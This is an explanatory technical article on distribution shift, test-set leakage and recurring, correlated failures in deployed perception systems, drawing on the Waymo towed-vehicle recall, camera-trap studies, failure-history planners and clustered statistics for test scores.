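# Distribution shift and recurring failures in deployed perception systems: measuring, monitoring and repairing them

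## What a test set assumes and what a deployed system meets

A perception system turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into statements about its surroundings, such as "pedestrian ahead". Automated cars, drones, warehouse robots and the driver-assistance features of ordinary cars all depend on perception systems. Most contain neural networks, which engineers fit to a large collection of labelled recordings and then score on recordings they kept out of the fitting. A good score can mislead for at least two reasons. The data the system receives in use may differ from the recordings, which engineers call distribution shift. Conditions on a real road also persist and return, so a failure under one of them tends to happen again, sometimes within minutes.

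On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck was driving straight along a shared centre turn lane, towing a pickup truck. The pickup faced backwards at an angle, so part of it stuck out into the traffic lane on the right. A driverless car from the robotaxi company Waymo came up from behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), which the company filed with the US road-safety regulator, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup several minutes later. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

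Waymo traced the collisions to a wrong forecast of the pickup's motion, not to a failure to see it. Its blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, meaning that the pickup kept pointing one way while travelling another. The regulator's letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), also cites only the prediction of a towed vehicle's movement. The fault therefore lay a step after detection, but the pattern still matters for perception. All 444 recalled vehicles had the affected software, so the same error could occur in any of them. Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare, which is probably right across all the miles its fleet drives, but that average was a poor guide to the risk on that road over the next few minutes.

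### How engineers train and score a model

Training starts from examples that people have labelled. Each example pairs an input *x*, say a camera image, with a correct answer *y*, which for an object detector is a set of boxes with a class for each ("car", "cyclist"). A loss function *l* measures how far the model's output *f(x)* lies from *y*, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over *n* examples:

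(1/*n*) Σ *l*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that this average stands in for the expected loss over the whole distribution *p(x, y)* that the examples come from, which nobody can collect in full.

Engineers then run the model on a test set, which is labelled data not used in training. To score a detector, they compare each predicted box with the labelled one by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection counts as correct if this ratio is above a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. Mean average precision (mAP) combines the two into one figure, on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, by averaging precision over levels of recall and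 then over classes.

Applying that figure to the road requires the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. "Identically distributed" means that the mix of weather, places and objects in use matches the mix in the test set. "Independent" means that, once the overall mix is known, seeing one example does not help predict the next. If both hold, a detector that misses 5 per cent of pedestrians in a large test set will miss about 5 per cent in use, and one miss will not make the next more likely.

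### Why shuffling is not enough

Driving data arrives as video, in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If engineers make a test set by pooling the frames, shuffling them and holding some back, the model can be tested on images almost the same as those it trained on. Engineers call this data leakage. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a car manufacturer. All six who worked directly on data and models had encountered leakage, at work or in academic projects, and most attributed it to how the data was split. One described pooling the images from several vehicles and drawing 70 per cent at random for training.

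In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) measured how much leakage can raise a test score. They trained a detector on five of the seven driving sequences in a Volvo dataset of 6,285 images and tested it on the other two, where it reached an mAP of 0.486. They then copied test images into the training set, a tenth at a time, and retrained. The score rose to 0.595 with a tenth of the test images leaked and to 0.835 with all of them, though the detector had become no better at handling new roads. Exact copies are a harsher form of leakage than neighbouring frames, so these figures are best read as an upper range.

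The same study looked for near-copies in KITTI, a driving benchmark that thousands of papers have used. The researchers made their own 70/30 split of its labelled images and compared perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for similar-looking images. They found 851 pairs of a training image and a test image with identical hashes. They found no identical pairs in the Volvo data, which they had split by whole sequences. The detector scored 0.852 on KITTI, and the researchers attribute much of that score to the near-copies. They may be right, but the two datasets also differ in difficulty, so the gap between 0.486 and 0.852 cannot be attributed to leakage alone.

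Keeping each sequence on one side of the split, the remedy that the interviewed engineers favour, stops neighbouring frames from appearing in both training and test data, but the same streets can still appear in both. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 drives that cover only about five square kilometres of Boston and Singapore. Its makers had split it by time, yet over 80 per cent of the validation and test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. Whether such samples are independent depends on what the model has to predict. The split is arguably fair for detecting cars, since the cars will have moved on, but plainly unfair for mapping lanes, because a model can score well by recalling lanes it saw in training. When the researchers retrained lane-mapping models on splits with no shared streets, some lost more than 45 points of mAP on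 a 100-point scale.

A test set from other streets in the same city is more independent of the training data, and one from another city is more independent still, but the farther away it is collected, the less it resembles the training distribution. This distribution shift can make the test more useful for a company about to expand to a new city, but misleading for a shuttle that will drive the same loop for years.

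Ordinary photo collections come closer to the ideal. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found overlap between training and evaluation images in every dataset it analysed, but the rates were below 2 per cent for the test images of ImageNet, the best-known collection of web photographs. The habit of treating test images as independent draws developed with data of this kind, where it does less harm.

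### Streams, scenes, encounters and conditions

A deployed system receives a stream, the ordered sequence of its sensor data. A car's camera that records ten frames a second delivers 300 images in thirty seconds, and all of them may show the same street in the same light with the same parked vans. A continuous stretch like this, in one place under one set of conditions, is called a scene. At 50 kilometres an hour the car moves about 1.4 metres between frames, and when it stops at a red light, the frames are nearly identical.

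An encounter is one meeting between the car and something that matters within a scene, such as a stopped school bus, however many frames it fills. If the bus stays in view for eight seconds, the encounter fills 80 frames, and a system that misses the bus in all of them has failed once for safety purposes, not 80 times. A condition is a describable feature of scenes that can persist or return, such as low sun, fog or a towed vehicle. In Phoenix, the two cars each had one stream and one encounter, and both encounters involved the same condition.

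Test sets built from drives have the same structure, even when a table of results lists only frames. Argoverse 2, the other dataset in the mapping study, contains about 158,000 annotated samples from 1,000 sequences that last 15 seconds on average. Nearby frames, and the errors on them, tend to resemble each other, which is called temporal correlation. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent examples that would carry as much information, is therefore smaller than the frame count, often by a wide margin.

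### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Here *p* is the distribution in training and *q* is the one in use. The joint distribution of inputs *x* and answers *y* factors as *p(x)p(y|x)* or as *p(y)p(x|y)*. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) states the usual definitions of shift, which hold one factor fixed and let the other change.

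| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs: *q(x)* ≠ *p(x)* | The right answer for a given input, *p(y\|x)* | A model trained in clear weather drives in fog. A pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian. |
| Label shift (also prior probability shift) | How common each class is: *q(y)* ≠ *p(y)* | The look of each class, *p(x\|y)* | A car leaves the motorway for a shopping street. Pedestrians look as they always did, but there are many more of them. |
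| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input: *q(y\|x)* ≠ *p(y\|x)* | The inputs, *p(x)* | A new labelling guide counts people on electric scooters as cyclists. The old one counted them as pedestrians. |

Real shifts seldom fit a single definition. Fog alters the images and also keeps some pedestrians at home, so it causes both covariate shift and label shift. The definitions are still useful because a repair has to rely on something that stayed the same. Dive into Deep Learning points out that learning a robust classifier is impossible if the training and deployment distributions may differ in any way at all. An adversary could leave every image unchanged and swap the names of the classes, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the change.

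The textbook also gives an example of covariate shift. A company building self-driving cars trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed disastrously in a real car. The engine had rendered every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. The test images had the same flaw, so testing did not reveal the problem.

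### Shift and correlation are separate problems

A stream of inputs can have distribution shift or correlation between inputs without the other, though people often confuse them because they usually occur together on the road. Suppose a car drives the streets where its maker gathered the training data, through the same seasons. Each frame resembles the last, so the inputs are correlated, but over a year they match the training distribution. If a thousand cars in a new city instead each send one snapshot taken at a random moment, the snapshots are almost uncorrelated, but the distribution has shifted because they all come from a place the model never trained on.

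In *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, Yuan, Xie and Li (2023) study models that keep adjusting themselves during use. They sort earlier work by whether the distribution in use is fixed or keeps changing, and by whether samples arrive independently or in correlated order. They argue that driving involves the harder case of each, because the weather and location keep changing and consecutive samples are correlated. A car on a highway encounters many vehicles in a row, and a car in town encounters many pedestrians in a row.

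The two problems also affect accuracy differently. Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025) measured them separately in *ADVMEM*. They built a benchmark from short video sequences that each follow one object. A standard image classifier misclassified 9.4 per cent of clean test images. They then took one frame per sequence, so that no object appeared twice, shuffled the frames and applied heavy artificial fog, noise and blur. This shift alone raised the error rate to 62.4 per cent. In a separate trial on small distorted photographs, they repeated images within each batch to imitate a video clip. A classifier with fixed parameters had an error rate of 44.1 per cent both with and without the repeats.

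The second result is no surprise once one thinks about it. A fixed classifier that handles each image on its own gives the same output wherever the image stands in the stream, so correlation leaves its long-run error rate alone. What correlation changes is the spacing. The errors come in runs, and one trip may have none while the next has hundreds. (Models that adapt during use are another matter, and several in the same trial got much worse.)

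### Random errors and systematic weaknesses

A network with fixed parameters gives practically the same output every time for the same image, so its errors are not random in the way dice rolls are. An error is instead called random when no describable condition predicts it. A systematic weakness is a condition under which the system fails much more often than it does on average.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, put this formally. Give each object *s* in a test set *D* an error value *eₛ*, which is 1 if the model got the object wrong and 0 if not. For a slice *S*, a subset that shares a condition and that engineers score separately, the error rate is

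(1/|*S*|) Σ *eₛ*, summed over the objects in *S*,

and the slice is weak if this rate lies significantly above the rate for all of *D*. One further requirement keeps the definition from being empty. Anyone could collect the model's mistakes into a pile and report an error rate of 100 per cent, and would have learned nothing. The slice needs a description that makes sense without reference to the errors, such as "pedestrians more than 90 per cent hidden". Ideally the description comes from the operational design domain, the list of conditions for which the maker designed the system.

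An average error rate can obscure a much higher rate in some conditions. In an invented example, a detector misses 500 of 10,000 pedestrians, or 5 per cent, and 400 of the 10,000 stand against low sun. If lighting made no difference, the detector would miss about 20 of those 400. If it misses 160 of them instead, its error rate is 40 per cent in low sun and about 3.5 per cent otherwise. A car that drives west every evening would face low sun more often than the test set does, so its error rate would be higher than 5 per cent.

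Waymo's recall report describes the Phoenix defect almost as if defining a slice. The rear axle of the towed vehicle has a significant steer angle, so the vehicle stays at an angle to the tow truck and does not follow in its track. Two collisions show that the software could fail in this condition, but the public record gives no failure rate because Waymo has not published how many such vehicles its cars passed without trouble.

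### Steady outputs can be wrong

A perception system is temporally consistent when its outputs over successive frames agree with each other and with how objects can move. A car that is 30 metres ahead in one frame should not be 45 metres ahead a tenth of a second later. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025), a survey, explains that consistency matters in practice because jittery detections pass into the planning software and can make the vehicle drive erratically. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives an example from a rainy night, in which a model's confidence in a stop sign rose at first and then dropped when it should have kept rising.

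A system can be correct without being consistent, or the reverse. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) tested a model that divides each video frame into objects without reference to earlier frames. It did as well on individual frames as models that use earlier ones, but the identities it gave the objects swapped at random between frames, so object 3 in one frame could be object 5 in the next.

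The reverse case, in which a detector is consistently wrong, is more dangerous on a road. If it misses the same pedestrian in 40 consecutive frames, smoothing its output over time won't recover the missed detections. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for missed objects, calls this kind of failure silent because the planning software gets no sign that anything is missing.

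## Why a weakness seen once tends to return

How likely a detector is to miss a second pedestrian depends on why it missed the first. If low sun caused the first miss and the sun is still low, a second miss is likely. If a momentary computer glitch caused it, the first miss is almost no guide to the second. A small model with two levels of chance shows how large the difference can be.

### A model with two levels

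On the first level, a condition is drawn at random, such as low sun, fog or ordinary daylight. On the second, the system has an encounter under that condition and fails with a probability *p* that depends on the condition. Although the software stays fixed, the outcome varies because encounters under the same condition differ in detail. In low sun, for example, the network may detect a pedestrian in a dark coat and miss one in a pale coat. The probability *p* is the share of encounters under that condition in which the system fails.

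Let E[·] stand for an average over conditions, weighted by how often the system meets them. A random encounter then ends in failure with probability E[*p*]. Two encounters under the same condition both end in failure with probability E[*p*²], because each fails with chance *p* once the condition is settled. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that a system which has just failed will fail again under the same condition:

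P(second failure | first failure, same condition) = E[*p*²] / E[*p*] = E[*p*] + Var(*p*) / E[*p*]

Variance is never negative, so this chance is at least the average E[*p*], and equals it only if every condition has the same failure chance.

As an invented example, suppose that a system meets a certain condition in 2 per cent of its encounters. It fails 60 per cent of the time under that condition and 0.2 per cent of the time otherwise.

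E[*p*] = 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0140

E[*p*²] = 0.02 × 0.6² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.0072

E[*p*²] / E[*p*] ≈ 0.52

The system fails in 1.4 per cent of encounters on average, but after one failure the chance of another under the same condition is about 52 per cent. The chance rises because 86 per cent of all failures happen under the weak condition, so a failure is strong evidence that this condition is present. A success is much weaker evidence that it is absent, and lowers the chance of failure in the next encounter under the same condition only from 1.4 to 0.7 per cent.

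The algebra comes from the study of redundant software. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) considered computers that run several programs, each written separately to the same specification, and act on the majority's answer. It defined an intensity θ(*x*), the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. The probability that two randomly chosen programs fail together is the average of θ², which exceeds the product of their separate failure rates by the variance of θ. They therefore fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input. In the perception model, conditions replace inputs, and successive encounters replace the separate programs. A follow-up paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that the choice of input and the choice of program have exactly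 symmetric roles in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

### Failing again soon and failing again eventually

The 52 per cent figure applies only to another encounter under the same condition, and conditions change. Suppose that each encounter has a 0.9 probability of keeping the previous encounter's condition, and that otherwise a new one is drawn at random from the whole mix. The probability of failure at the first encounter after a failure is then 0.9 × 0.516 + 0.1 × 0.014, or about 47 per cent. It falls to about 19 per cent by the tenth encounter and about 3.5 per cent by the thirtieth. If a new condition is drawn every time, the probability returns to 1.4 per cent at the next encounter.

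Failures cluster in time only if some conditions are worse than others and conditions persist. Fog can last all morning, a badly towed truck stays on the road for a few minutes, and a dark tunnel entrance is over in a second or two but is there again on the next trip.

The long-run count of failures does not depend on clustering. Over 10,000 encounters the system fails about 140 times in either version of the example, and about 120 of those failures happen under the weak condition. Even if conditions never persist, the weak one turns up about once in every 50 encounters. The system fails in 60 per cent of those cases and will keep doing so until it is repaired, because a fixed program does not change after a miss. A repair that cut the failure rate under the weak condition to 0.2 per cent would bring the overall rate down to 0.2 per cent, a sevenfold improvement. Eckhardt and Lee assumed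 that each input arrives independently of the last, so their result does not depend on persistence.

Failures scattered evenly over a year of logs may still come mostly from one condition. Under the model, even scatter is evidence that conditions change quickly, so an engineer can't conclude from it that the failures are random.

### Where unequal failure chances come from

One reason a weakness returns is that training lowers the average loss over all examples. A condition that appears in one example in a thousand contributes very little to that average, so a network can remain poor at handling it and still have a low average loss. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* describes large amounts of data covering every possible road condition as the only known remedy, and warns that synthetic substitutes can make real-world performance worse. Calling this the only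 remedy is probably too strong, since a car can also slow down when its perception is poor. But nobody can record every condition, and the missing ones are mostly rare.

A network can also learn the wrong cue. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial labelling service that recognized a cow in a pasture with a confidence of 0.99. For a picture of cattle on a beach, the service's top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no cow. Grass usually surrounds a cow in photographs, so a network that relies partly on grass does well until the grass is missing.

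To measure how much a change of place matters, the researchers used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. Biologists fix each camera in one spot, where it takes a picture when something warm or moving passes. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures taken on even days at ten of the locations, then tested it on pictures from odd days at the same ten and from nine locations it had never seen. The species were much the same everywhere, but the background, light and camera differed.

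The classifier named the wrong animal in 19.06 per cent of images from familiar locations and 41.04 per cent of images from new ones. Cropping each image to the animal, which removed most of the background, cut the rates by about half, to 8.14 and 19.56 per cent, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Background therefore explains only part of the difference, and lighting and viewing angle probably explain some of the rest. Finding animals transferred better to new locations than naming them did, with a detector's mAP falling only from about 77 to about 71. Scoring each burst of pictures by its most confident frame nearly closed that gap.

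Training on more images from the same locations did little to improve accuracy at new ones, which was 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the images from each training location, 83.0 per cent with half and 83.4 per cent with all of them. In one three-frame burst at a new location, the classifier labelled a bobcat as a cat in every frame, with an average confidence of 0.82. The study did not follow single cameras over time, but a camera trap stays in place, so the classifier would probably make the same mistake if a bobcat took the same path the next night.

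These networks are old, and their error rates are weak evidence about current models, but researchers still use the images. *WildIng* (2026) uses these images and pictures from the African savanna to test how well recognition carries over between regions. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019), on the same task, adds that species absent from the training data are a second cause of failure in new regions.

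Sensors have limits that no training data can remove. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes a missed object from a blind region, an area that the system never observes because of where a sensor sits or how wide its view is, so the same area around the vehicle is hidden on every trip. A stereo camera estimates distance by matching patches between a left and a right image, so it has trouble with any blank wall, where every patch looks like its neighbours.

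Finally, many causes of error stay in one place, and machines keep returning to it. Zhou and Krähenbühl (2026), in *Compressed Map Priors for 3D Perception*, point out that current automated cars mostly operate inside a mapped area and that a fleet drives the same streets repeatedly. They gave three camera-based detectors a compact memory of each place, learned from earlier drives. On nuScenes, mAP rose by 1.0 to 3.7 points on a 100-point scale. The method relies on the overlap between training and test streets in nuScenes, which would be a flaw in a test of unfamiliar roads. The gains suggest that some detection errors come from fixed features of a place.

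### Identical software across a fleet

The two-level model also applies to encounters involving different cars that run the same software. If one car fails under a condition, another has the same 52 per cent chance of failing under it. Human drivers differ from such a fleet because their blind spots vary from person to person. Suppose the weak condition in the example is a fog bank over a city, and 1,000 cars with the same software each have one encounter in it. About 600 of them fail, compared with the 14 expected from the average rate. If each car had its own software with its own weak condition, the long-run total of failures could be the same, but only some of the cars would be vulnerable to the fog.

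Eckhardt and Lee note that in the extreme case, where every version of a program contains every fault, extra versions add no reliability. Copies of one program fit this case. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026), a study of software that processes a satellite catalogue, describes a partial version. Two supposedly separate checks imported the same table of status codes, so they could not disagree about a code on any input, and both were wrong together. The study calls this correlation total rather than statistical. Someone found the errors only on a second pass, by reading the catalogue's own documentation. A second car, or a second computer in the same car, is a poor check on the first if both use the same network.

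Different software helps less than one might hope. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), researchers had AI coding agents write many versions of a program in several programming languages and ran each on a million inputs. Twenty-seven versions never failed, 18 failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs, and the worst failed on 10,469. Versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the groups that failed together included different agents and languages, because some inputs are hard. The follow-up to Eckhardt and Lee found that versions developed by deliberately different methods are less likely to fail together. For perception, that would favour a second system with another kind of sensor over a second network trained on the same images.

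Cars in a real fleet differ slightly. One has a dirty lens, another a slightly misaligned camera, and software updates reach cars at different times. Because of these differences, a weakness may not affect every car equally, but the cars still share it. Shared weaknesses also have an advantage, because one car's failure is a warning about all the others and a single repair can reach every car.

### Evidence from repeated visits

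If the model is right, past failures at a place should help to forecast new ones. Gurău, Rao and colleagues tested this in *Learn from experience* (2017). They drove one route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, collecting about 70,000 frames over 60 kilometres. They then ran two pedestrian detectors on the images, an older one built on hand-designed image features and a neural network called MS-CNN.

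For each place, they recorded correct detections as successes, and false alarms and missed pedestrians as failures. They started by assuming that every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely, then updated that assumption with Bayes' rule. After *k* successes in *n* observations, the estimate of the success rate is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*, whose mean is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Two successes in ten observations give a mean of 25 per cent. Before the detector saw the new frame, a decision rule determined whether the car should drive itself or hand over to a human. When both kinds of mistake counted as equally bad and the threshold was 0.6, the car handed over if the success rate was more likely than not to be below 0.6.

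The researchers built the record in two ways. One used all past observations near the car's GPS position. The other used only those from nearby images that looked similar to the current one, so a night drive drew mainly on earlier night drives. They evaluated each drive with a record made from the other seven. The error rates below were calculated by dividing the shares of frames they published for the threshold of 0.6.

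| Detector | Past observations used | Frames with an error where the record favoured self-driving | Frames with an error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | Same place | 21% | 45% |
| Hand-designed features | Same place, similar look | 30% | 53% |
| MS-CNN | Same place | 41% | 52% |
| MS-CNN | Same place, similar look | 43% | 54% |

Past failures predicted new ones, clearly for the older detector and modestly for the neural network. For the older detector, the record based on position alone was very conservative, with less than 7 per cent of the route approved, compared with 41 per cent for the record that also used appearance. Some causes were easy to see, such as a bicycle rack that set off a false detection every time, a pole mistaken for a pedestrian, and images that were too dark at the entrance to a tunnel and too bright at its exit.

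The main doubt is whether the ground truth was accurate. Labelling 70,000 frames by hand was impractical, so Gurău and colleagues used the output of a lidar-based detector instead. They suspected that MS-CNN sometimes found real pedestrians that the lidar detector had missed, which would explain why the better detector seems to make more errors. A lidar detector can also fail repeatedly at the same places, so its errors may account for some of the recurrence in the table. The forecasts also fluctuated so much that, in one setting, the decision to drive or hand over switched every metre on average.

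*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), a survey, describes a system by Hawke and colleagues that retrained a pedestrian detector with images from one location. The detector did better there on the next drive, which would have been unlikely if its errors had not been repeating.

A record tied to a place can help only after the machine has failed there. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021) tried to tie the record to the condition instead. Their robot used a stereo camera to avoid obstacles. They trained one network to spot the parts of an image where the distance estimate was likely to be wrong, using a depth camera's measurements as the correct answers. A second network learned which of those parts tended to precede a navigation failure. The planner divided its map into segments, each with an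 estimated chance of failure, and raised that estimate when the robot failed on a segment or saw something there that resembled an earlier cause of failure.

This planner was compared with one that only counted past failures on each segment. Both had to complete random trips in places absent from the training data: a 60-square-metre maze, a whole floor of a building, and a simulated town. Severe failures were collisions and other events that ended the trip for good.

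| Test | Trips | Trips completed, counting planner | Trips completed, planner using images | Severe failures avoided, counting planner | Severe failures avoided, planner using images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 11 | 73% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Building floor | 20 | 80% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| Simulation | 100 | 83% | 97% | 60% | 93% |

The counting planner's results are direct evidence that failures recur. Using only the locations of the robot's earlier failures, it avoided more than half of the severe failures. The other planner did better, which shows that many of the causes could be recognized in places the robot had never visited. The causes were mostly reflective surfaces and textureless obstacles, which are hard for stereo matching everywhere. The real-robot tests were small, with only five severe failures to avoid in the maze and nine on the building floor. The researchers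 had also put difficult obstacles in the maze on purpose, so the results don't show how common such weaknesses are in an ordinary building.

Rabiee and colleagues also trained a single network to predict failures directly from the whole image. It did about as well as their method in the familiar environment but much worse in a new one, presumably because it had learned to recognize the familiar places. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) extended the idea with a method that learns to predict a perception system's errors without human labels. This reduced failures in a robot's estimate of its own position.

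Recent robots keep such records in other forms. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, describes one system that attaches notes about failures to the places it visits and consults them when it returns, and another that stores the first wrong decision on a route. The survey adds that notes about particular locations become useless in a new building, though a general lesson may still apply, and that an old estimate of how easy some ground is to cross fails once the ground has changed.

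### Errors that do not return and errors that someone brings back

Some errors have causes that do not recur predictably. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* lists overloaded processors, scheduling delays and poor synchronization between components among the causes of late or missing detections. If a processor stalls for a tenth of a second at a random moment, the next pedestrian is no more at risk than any other. But a processor that stalls because a crowded crossing contains too many objects will tend to stall at the next crowded crossing, so a timing fault can also be a systematic weakness. Other failures stop recurring because the world changes, as when the council removes the bicycle rack.

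A single failure in a log rarely shows whether it was systematic or due to chance, but rerunning the scenario many times can, where engineers have the resources. In *RoboVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) ran each of 5,480 simulated indoor navigation scenarios 20 times to separate the two. At the failure rates in the invented example, a scenario under the weak condition would fail in about 12 of 20 runs, while any other scenario would have a 4 per cent chance of failing at least once. The RoboVAST runs covered a robot's whole navigation software, so a scenario that keeps failing could have its cause outside perception.

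Anyone who knows which condition triggers a weakness and can arrange it can cause the failure repeatedly, in every car that runs the software, without access to the software itself. A low average failure rate does not protect against this. In the invented example, the rate of 1.4 per cent was low only because the weak condition made up 2 per cent of encounters, and a person who controls how often the condition occurs can push the rate towards 60 per cent. An attacker cannot exploit a random error this way, because there is no condition to arrange. Repeatability also helps engineers, who can stage the condition on a test track as often as they need to.

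## How much a test score proves when frames resemble each other

If failures cluster by condition, even a large test set may give a detector only a few independent chances to fail, so its score is less certain than the frame count suggests. Suppose a detector gets 2 per cent of 200,000 test frames wrong. If the frames were independent, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200,000), or about 0.06 percentage points. If they come from 1,000 scenes of 200 frames each, the true margin could easily be ten times as wide. To estimate it, an engineer chooses units that can be treated as independent, estimates how similar errors are within a unit, and widens the margin to match.

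### Choosing the independent unit

Neighbouring video frames are too alike to count as independent test cases. In 555 videos from the ImageNet VID dataset, *Pack and Detect* (2018) found that the areas containing objects overlapped by 94.4 per cent on average from one frame to the next. Whole scenes are safer to treat as independent, but two scenes from the same drive share a camera and probably the weather, and if it rained all day, every scene from that day was recorded in rain.

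The right unit depends on how the data were produced. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored a collision monitor on 6,019 nuScenes frames but treated the scene as the unit, because the frames come from only 150 scenes. *PlanContext* (2026), a benchmark of driving decisions, built several test cases from each of 5,911 physical scenes and kept the cases from one scene together. *Language2Drive* (2026) also used scenes for nuScenes, but grouped the test cases from a second dataset by the 19 original recordings they came from.

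When it isn't clear whether the scene or the day is the right unit, the engineer can calculate the margin both ways and use the wider one. The margin calculated by day may be unreliable, though, because a thousand scenes can come from only 40 days, and most methods for calculating the margin work poorly with few units.

### Effective sample size

The within-scene correlation ρ measures how much more alike errors are within a scene than across scenes. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a statistical paper on medical trials, defines it as the share of total variance that lies between clusters (here, scenes). ρ is 0 if frames from one scene are no more alike than frames from different scenes, and 1 if every frame in a scene has the same outcome.

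Let *v* be the variance of a single frame's outcome, which for an error rate *e* is *e*(1 − *e*). The mean of *m* frames from one scene has variance (*v*/*m*)[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. With *n* frames in all, from independent scenes of *m* frames each, the overall error rate has variance (*v*/*n*)[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. Independent frames would give *v*/*n*, so the correlated frames carry as much information as

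*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 200,000 frames, 200 to a scene, and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 100.5 and the effective sample size is about 1,990. The margin grows from ±0.06 to about ±0.6 points, so the true error rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6 per cent.

| Within-scene correlation ρ | Effective sample size | 95% margin on a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | ±0.06 points |
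| 0.01 | 66,890 | ±0.11 points |
| 0.1 | 9,569 | ±0.28 points |
| 0.5 | 1,990 | ±0.62 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | ±0.87 points |

Extra frames from the same scenes add almost nothing to the effective sample size once ρ is substantial. At ρ = 0.5, recording twice as many frames in each scene would raise it from 1,990 to 1,995, while recording twice as many scenes would double it. A single scene can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent frames. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which applies the same formula to people's ratings of chatbots, notes that reaching this limit would take infinitely many observations.

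To estimate ρ, the engineer can pick wrong frames at random and count how often another frame from the same scene is also wrong. If that share is *q* and the error rate is *e*, then ρ = (*q* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). With *e* = 2 per cent and *q* = 51 per cent, ρ is 0.5. For the invented system in the two-level model, where the chance of a repeat failure is 52 per cent, ρ is 0.51. The estimate has to come from the system's errors, because similar images can have different outcomes, and two detectors can have different values of ρ on the same frames.

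Borrowing a value from another field would be risky. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in that field lie between 0 and 0.20 for groups such as students in one seminar. Frames a tenth of a second apart are probably much more alike than those students. The same paper recommends using the average cluster size for *m* when sizes vary little, and the largest size for a cautious answer.

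The formula treats any two frames of a scene as equally correlated, which is reasonable for a 20-second clip but not for an hour-long drive. If the correlation fades exponentially with the gap between frames, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives an effective sample size of about *k*/(2τ) for *k* frames, where τ is the number of frames over which the correlation falls to 37 per cent. An hour at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames, so if τ is 50 frames, or five seconds, the effective sample size is about 360. This is an overestimate if the whole drive took place in fog, since the correlation due to the fog does not fade.

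### Clustered standard errors and resampling

An engineer can also calculate the margin directly, without estimating ρ. Let *s*ᵢ꜀ be 1 if the system got frame *i* of scene *c* wrong and 0 if not, and let *s̄* be the overall error rate. The clustered standard error is

SE = (1/*n*) √( Σ꜀ ( Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ꜀ − *s̄*) )² )

and the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times this. The deviations within a scene add up before squaring, so one scene with 150 wrong frames widens the margin far more than 150 scenes with one wrong frame each.

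Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for tests of language models, whose questions often come in groups about the same passage. On three such tests, the clustered standard error was 3.05, 1.88 and 1.10 times the ordinary one, so the size of the correction is hard to guess. The square of this ratio is called the design effect. According to *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, ρ can be estimated as (design effect − 1)/(cluster size − 1). For scenes of 200 frames and a ratio of 10, the design effect is 100 and ρ is 99/199, or about 0.5. The engineer can use this estimate to decide how many scenes the next test needs.

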